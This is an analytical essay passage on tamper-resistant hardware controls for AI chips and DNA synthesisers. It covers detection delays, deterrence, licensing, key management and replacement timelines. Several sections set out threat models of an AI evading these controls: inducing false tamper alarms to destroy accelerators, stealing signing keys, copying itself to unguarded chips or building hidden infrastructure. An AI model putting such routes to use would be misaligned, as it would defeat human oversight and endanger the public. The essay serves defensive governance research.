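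Suppose the synthesiser's chip is tamper-resistant but has no sensors, and opening it takes seven hours. If a burglar starts on Friday night and the staff return on Monday morning, the attack succeeds with two days to spare. If a guard checks the machine every two hours and can stop an intruder within half an hour, the burglar has at most two and a half hours and fails. The chip's security therefore depends on how often someone checks the machine and how quickly they can stop an intruder. If the burglar takes the machine away, the police have to find it within seven hours to stop the attack.

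With a tamper-evident chip, $D$ is the time until the next inspection, so inspectors can prevent only harm that takes longer than $D$. If the machine can build a strand of DNA in a day, a monthly inspection would reveal the tampering too late. It may be soon enough to stop an AI training run. The Chinese company DeepSeek took 56 days to train its V3 model, according to Petrie and Aarne, so monthly inspectors would visit at least once during a run of that length and could stop it if they found broken seals.

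A tamper-responsive chip needs no guard or inspector, because its sensors and erasing circuit respond within thousandths of a second. The race between the drill and the erasure of the keys was an example of the delay condition. Petrie and Aarne also describe an enclosure that needs no battery. It uses a physically unclonable function, which derives a key from tiny manufacturing differences in the enclosure's mesh. Cutting the mesh changes the measurements, so the chip can no longer reconstruct its key. But reconstructing the key may take seconds, so this method alone could react too slowly to some attacks, and they suggest adding active sensors.

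The best existing enclosures seem good, but not good enough to rely on against a state. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with the highest rating under the US standard, made by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, but Petrie and Aarne thought states probably could, at a cost per device that was hard to estimate. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also lists protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open problem.

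Protecting only the guard may not be enough either. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for tamper protection wherever an AI accelerator holds confidential data in readable form, because the accelerator must decrypt data to compute with it.

An AI attacking over a network does not touch the mesh, and its attack may take seconds. Designers can add delay by making the synthesiser wait a day after accepting an order, while a different checker elsewhere examines the same proof. The delay would help if the first checker had accepted a false proof, but not if the AI had taken control of the chip, unless a separate circuit enforced the wait.

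### Attackers who hide and attackers who don't

Petrie and Aarne distinguish between covert adversaries, who break the rules only if they expect to escape detection, and overt adversaries, who are willing to break them openly. A company evading domestic regulation would be covert, and would probably tell only a few trusted employees because anyone who knew could inform the authorities. But larger groups can sometimes keep secrets too, as when dozens of Volkswagen employees worked on the changes that let its cars wrongly pass emissions tests.

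A state that secretly violated a treaty might use hundreds of specialists, and one that openly abandoned it might use thousands. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient against covert adversaries, but they want the device to disable itself if an overt one tampers with it, because a broken seal wouldn't deter a state that has already announced its withdrawal.

Ansari's case for tamper evidence concerns states that want to hide their violations. It follows the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* says the agency's safeguards aim to detect diversion in good time and to deter it through the risk of early detection.

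The IAEA also has a version of the delay condition. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's definition of conversion time, the time it takes to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. For plutonium that is already metal, the IAEA estimates seven to ten days, but it usually aims to detect a loss within a month. Inspectors may therefore arrive too late, and the system relies partly on states' fear of being caught.

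Physical inspection has practical advantages for AI chips. Ansari rates it as possible now, whereas more ambitious hardware needs years of research. States may also accept inspectors more readily than a foreign-controlled off-switch, and the IAEA has no power to shut down a reactor remotely. Seals can fail, and people can apparently defeat some Cold War designs. But Petrie and Aarne thought it would be difficult to defeat the seals on a large fraction of the chips in a data centre, where cameras are usually already running.

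They also cited the Biological Weapons Convention as a case where surprise inspections had made cheating harder. This is a poor example, because the convention has no routine inspections and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after signing it. The case instead suggests that a rule with weak inspection may not deter a determined state at all.

### Whether evidence deters an AI

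Suppose an attacker succeeds with probability $s$ and gains $G$ from success, and defenders catch it with probability $p$ and impose a penalty worth $F$. The attack is worthwhile when

$$sG > pF.$$

A firm that would save $10 million by breaking a rule, but would face a 50% chance of a $100 million fine, does better on average by complying. For an AI that doesn't mind any available punishment, the penalty $F$ is zero, so even certain detection doesn't deter it.

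An AI might still dislike being shut down or retrained, because either would stop it from pursuing its aims. Such an AI would have a reason to act covertly while people could still stop it. But if one successful attack would put it beyond their control, it would risk shutdown or retraining only if an attempt failed. Tamper evidence is weakest as a deterrent in this case. The DNA synthesiser may be an example, since one dangerous strand could be enough.

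Evidence of tampering can still influence the people involved. A technician who opens the enclosure for the AI can go to prison, even if the AI can't, and a hospital that expects an inspection has a reason to watch its machine. Authorities who found a broken seal would also know to look for whatever the machine had made. Early warning of a dangerous pathogen might save many lives, although it wouldn't prevent the release. And if the AI needed to repeat the attack on hundreds of machines, discovering the first attack would give defenders time to protect the other machines.

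### Using self-destruction to cause outages

A device that reacts quickly enough to stop an intruder can react before anyone has checked whether the alarm is real. If each of 100,000 accelerators has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in a year, and every alarm destroys the accelerator, the owners lose about 100 accelerators a year. If 72 accelerators share one enclosure, as they might in a modern server rack, one false alarm could destroy all of them.

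An AI might deliberately cause false alarms by varying an accelerator's workload until the voltage dips enough to trigger a tamper sensor meant to detect fault injection. Designers could reserve permanent destruction for signals that software can't produce, such as a cut in the mesh, and make the chip pause when the voltage dips. This would keep false alarms from destroying the hardware, but it would also let a person with a glitching tool keep trying.

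Licences create another way to cause outages. In Petrie's off-switch design, chips stop working unless they regularly receive a signed licence. Destroying every copy of the signing keys would permanently disable all the chips, and cutting the network for long enough would stop them temporarily. Petrie proposed keeping encrypted backups of the keys in several places and issuing licences that last for days. If the network failed for longer, someone could carry new licences to the chips on a storage device.

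Both remedies weaken security. Each backup is another copy of the key that someone could steal. A week-long licence gives a hospital a week to repair its connection, but also lets a thief use a stolen synthesiser for up to a week. In the delay condition, a longer licence increases $R$.

Sabotage might also be hard to distinguish from ordinary breakdowns. Petrie and Aarne cite a Meta training run on 16,000 accelerators that stopped 466 times in 54 days, mostly because of hardware problems. A few extra failures among so many could easily escape notice. They warn that a state might hide a flaw in FlexHEG that introduces unpredictable errors into a rival's work, much as Stuxnet secretly sabotaged Iranian centrifuges.

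### Attacks that develop faster than replacements

Once an attacker knows how to break a chip, the defenders may have to replace every chip of that type. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a new generation of guarded AI chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace unguarded ones. Changing the leading designs would take one to four years, and the older generation would then stay useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Their estimate is for introducing guards, but replacing faulty ones would involve much the same steps. Ansari cites a similar estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for widespread use.

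If a chip stays in service for $L$ years and an attacker learns to break it $t$ years after installation, it is exposed for a fraction

$$1 - \frac{t}{L}$$

of its life. With a four-year life, an attack that someone discovers after three years leaves the chip exposed for 25% of it. If they discover the attack after three months, the figure is about 94%. Roche took two years, with breaks, to develop the YubiKey attack, which would correspond to 50%. An AI that reduced this to a month would raise the figure to about 98%, unless chip factories also became much faster.

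The manufacturer may also keep selling the flawed chip while it designs a new one. If the new design takes two years and each chip lasts four, the last flawed chip leaves service six years after the discovery. If the attacker keeps the method secret, the manufacturer won't know to start the redesign.

Replacement is the slowest response, though, and faster ones may be enough. If the flaw allows an attack over the network, hospitals can unplug their synthesisers within hours, and a software update may follow in days or weeks. If no update can repair the flaw, hospitals would have to choose between losing their machines for years and keeping them in use with guards or inspectors.

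Old AI chips also become less important, unlike old synthesisers. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's installed chips was growing about 2.3-fold a year. If that rate lasted four years, total capacity would grow about 28-fold ($2.3^4$), and today's chips would provide less than 4% of it. But a ten-year-old synthesiser can still make a dangerous strand, so its owner would have to modify or destroy it.

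Some protection weakens with age even if nobody finds a flaw. One of Petrie's alternative security blocks uses no cryptography and stores 10,000 secret bits that the licensing authority also knows. To unlock the block for a month, the authority must supply 50 of those bits, which the block chooses at random. At one guess a second, someone who knew none of them would need up to $2^{50}$ seconds, or about 36 million years. But every licence reveals some of the secret bits. After about 100 licences over five years, an attacker who had recorded them all might know half the bits and have to guess only 25 of the 50 requested. That would take up to $2^{25}$ seconds, or about a year, so on an old chip this block would only delay an attacker.

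### Whether one break opens every machine

The time an attacker needs also depends on what the machines have in common. At Tarnovsky's rate of roughly 1,000 hours for the first chip and seven for each later one, attacking 1,000 chips with separate keys would take about 8,000 hours. If they all contained the same secret key, the first 1,000 hours would be enough.

Petrie therefore recommended that any secrets stored on a chip be unique to it, and that the authority use a separate signing key for each batch. With 100 batches, a thief who stole one signing key could unlock only 1% of the chips. This protects well against someone who needs thousands of accelerators. Aarne and Petrie noted that secretly training a powerful AI would require many compromised chips, but removing a finished model from the protected system might require only one.

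If an AI needs to steal only one key, using separate keys can make it more likely to succeed. Suppose 100 officials each hold the signing key for a different batch of synthesisers, and an AI has an independent 1% chance of stealing each key. The chance that it gets at least one is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, compared with 1% for a single, equally well-guarded key. Requiring several officials to sign every order, as a two-person rule does, avoids this problem.

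Several checkers can protect the synthesiser in a similar way if it accepts an order only when all of them approve. If five checkers each have an independent 0.1 chance of accepting a certain forbidden order, the chance that all five accept it is

$$0.1^5 = 0.00001.$$

But suppose there is also a 2% chance that they share a flaw that makes them all accept it. The total chance of failure is then

$$0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.00001 \approx 0.02001,$$

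or about 2%. With only two checkers it would be about 3%, so the last three reduce the risk by just one percentage point. More checkers could never bring it below 2%, and the designers would gain more by looking for what the existing ones have in common. They might use the same faulty specification or the same piece of open-source code, or have passed a review by the same AI.

Extra checkers also make outages more likely. If each checker wrongly rejects 1% of valid orders, independently of the others, five together will wrongly reject about 5%. An AI that wanted to stop the synthesiser would need to disable only one checker.

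### Going around the hardware

An AI may have no reason to attack a well-guarded chip if it can find an unguarded machine. Sandia National Laboratories recommends "balanced protection", meaning similar protection along every path to the target, because an intruder can avoid a strong door by going through an open window. If 10,000 synthesisers are in use and 99% have the chip, the AI could still target the other 100. Governments could have those machines modified or scrapped, or stop suppliers from selling the chemicals the machines use.

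The task is easier for AI chips in one respect, because few are produced and only a few companies make them. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that advanced data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. But they also mention customers who breached Nvidia's terms by connecting large numbers of gaming processors to train AI.

Aarne and Petrie accepted that people could still obtain small amounts of unguarded computing power, but they thought FlexHEG could govern the most powerful models, which they considered the most dangerous. They proposed registers of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres to prevent large secret stockpiles.

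That argument may weaken as AI training becomes more efficient. Ansari cites research showing that start-ups had already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on computers spread across continents. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion, so scattered unguarded chips were not yet a substitute for a data centre. But running a finished model takes much less computing power than training one, so an AI that had copied itself out of a guarded data centre might need only a modest number of unguarded chips to keep working.

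In the 2024 discussion with Dickson, a commenter raised a more extreme version of this problem, suggesting that a hostile AI could avoid the protected machines entirely by building its own infrastructure in a hidden place, perhaps underground. Omohundro agreed that this was potentially a huge problem. His long-term solution would require every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he thought the period before that would be the most dangerous.

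Omohundro also suggested that provable hardware could help people find hidden AIs. Countries might accept sensors on their territory if they had proof that the sensors would report only a specified kind of activity. This assumes that people know how a hidden AI would show up in sensor data, and that the sensors withstand tampering. Omohundro said that he did not yet understand the dynamics of such a system very well. The measures in his reply would not protect the first guarded machines, because most other machines would still be unguarded at that stage.

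### What the time is worth

A few years of protection could be valuable if people used them well. Biosafety researchers could improve their tests for dangerous sequences, and governments could bring older synthesisers under control and stockpile treatments. AI researchers could look for better ways to tell whether a system is trustworthy, while states negotiated limits on its use. Because hardware takes a long time to introduce, O'Gara and colleagues wanted research on it to begin before governments had decided whether they needed it.

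Ansari argues that rules for AI chips are feasible largely because so few companies can make the most advanced ones. If production spreads before tamper-resistant chips are ready, governments may no longer be able to require them.

The hardware could also make people less careful. Ansari warns that proposals which ignore determined attackers could create a false sense of security and delay better safeguards. If a chip resists attack for two years but leads a government to start work on an alternative three years late, the government is a year worse off.

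False confidence in the chip can also lead people to let an AI do more. Suppose the chip makes each AI-designed DNA order ten times less likely to cause harm. If hospitals trust it enough to accept 20 times as many orders, the expected number of harmful ones doubles. This objection is strongest where hospitals would otherwise keep the AI away from the synthesiser altogether. It is weaker where they would connect the AI anyway, because then even an imperfect chip reduces the risk.

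Regulators could limit this danger by deciding in advance when to stop trusting the chip. For example, approval to connect an AI to a synthesiser could expire after a year unless independent teams, using the best AI systems then available, had tried and failed to break the current chip. If the approval expired, the hospital would have to disconnect the AI, even if nobody had proved the chip unsafe.
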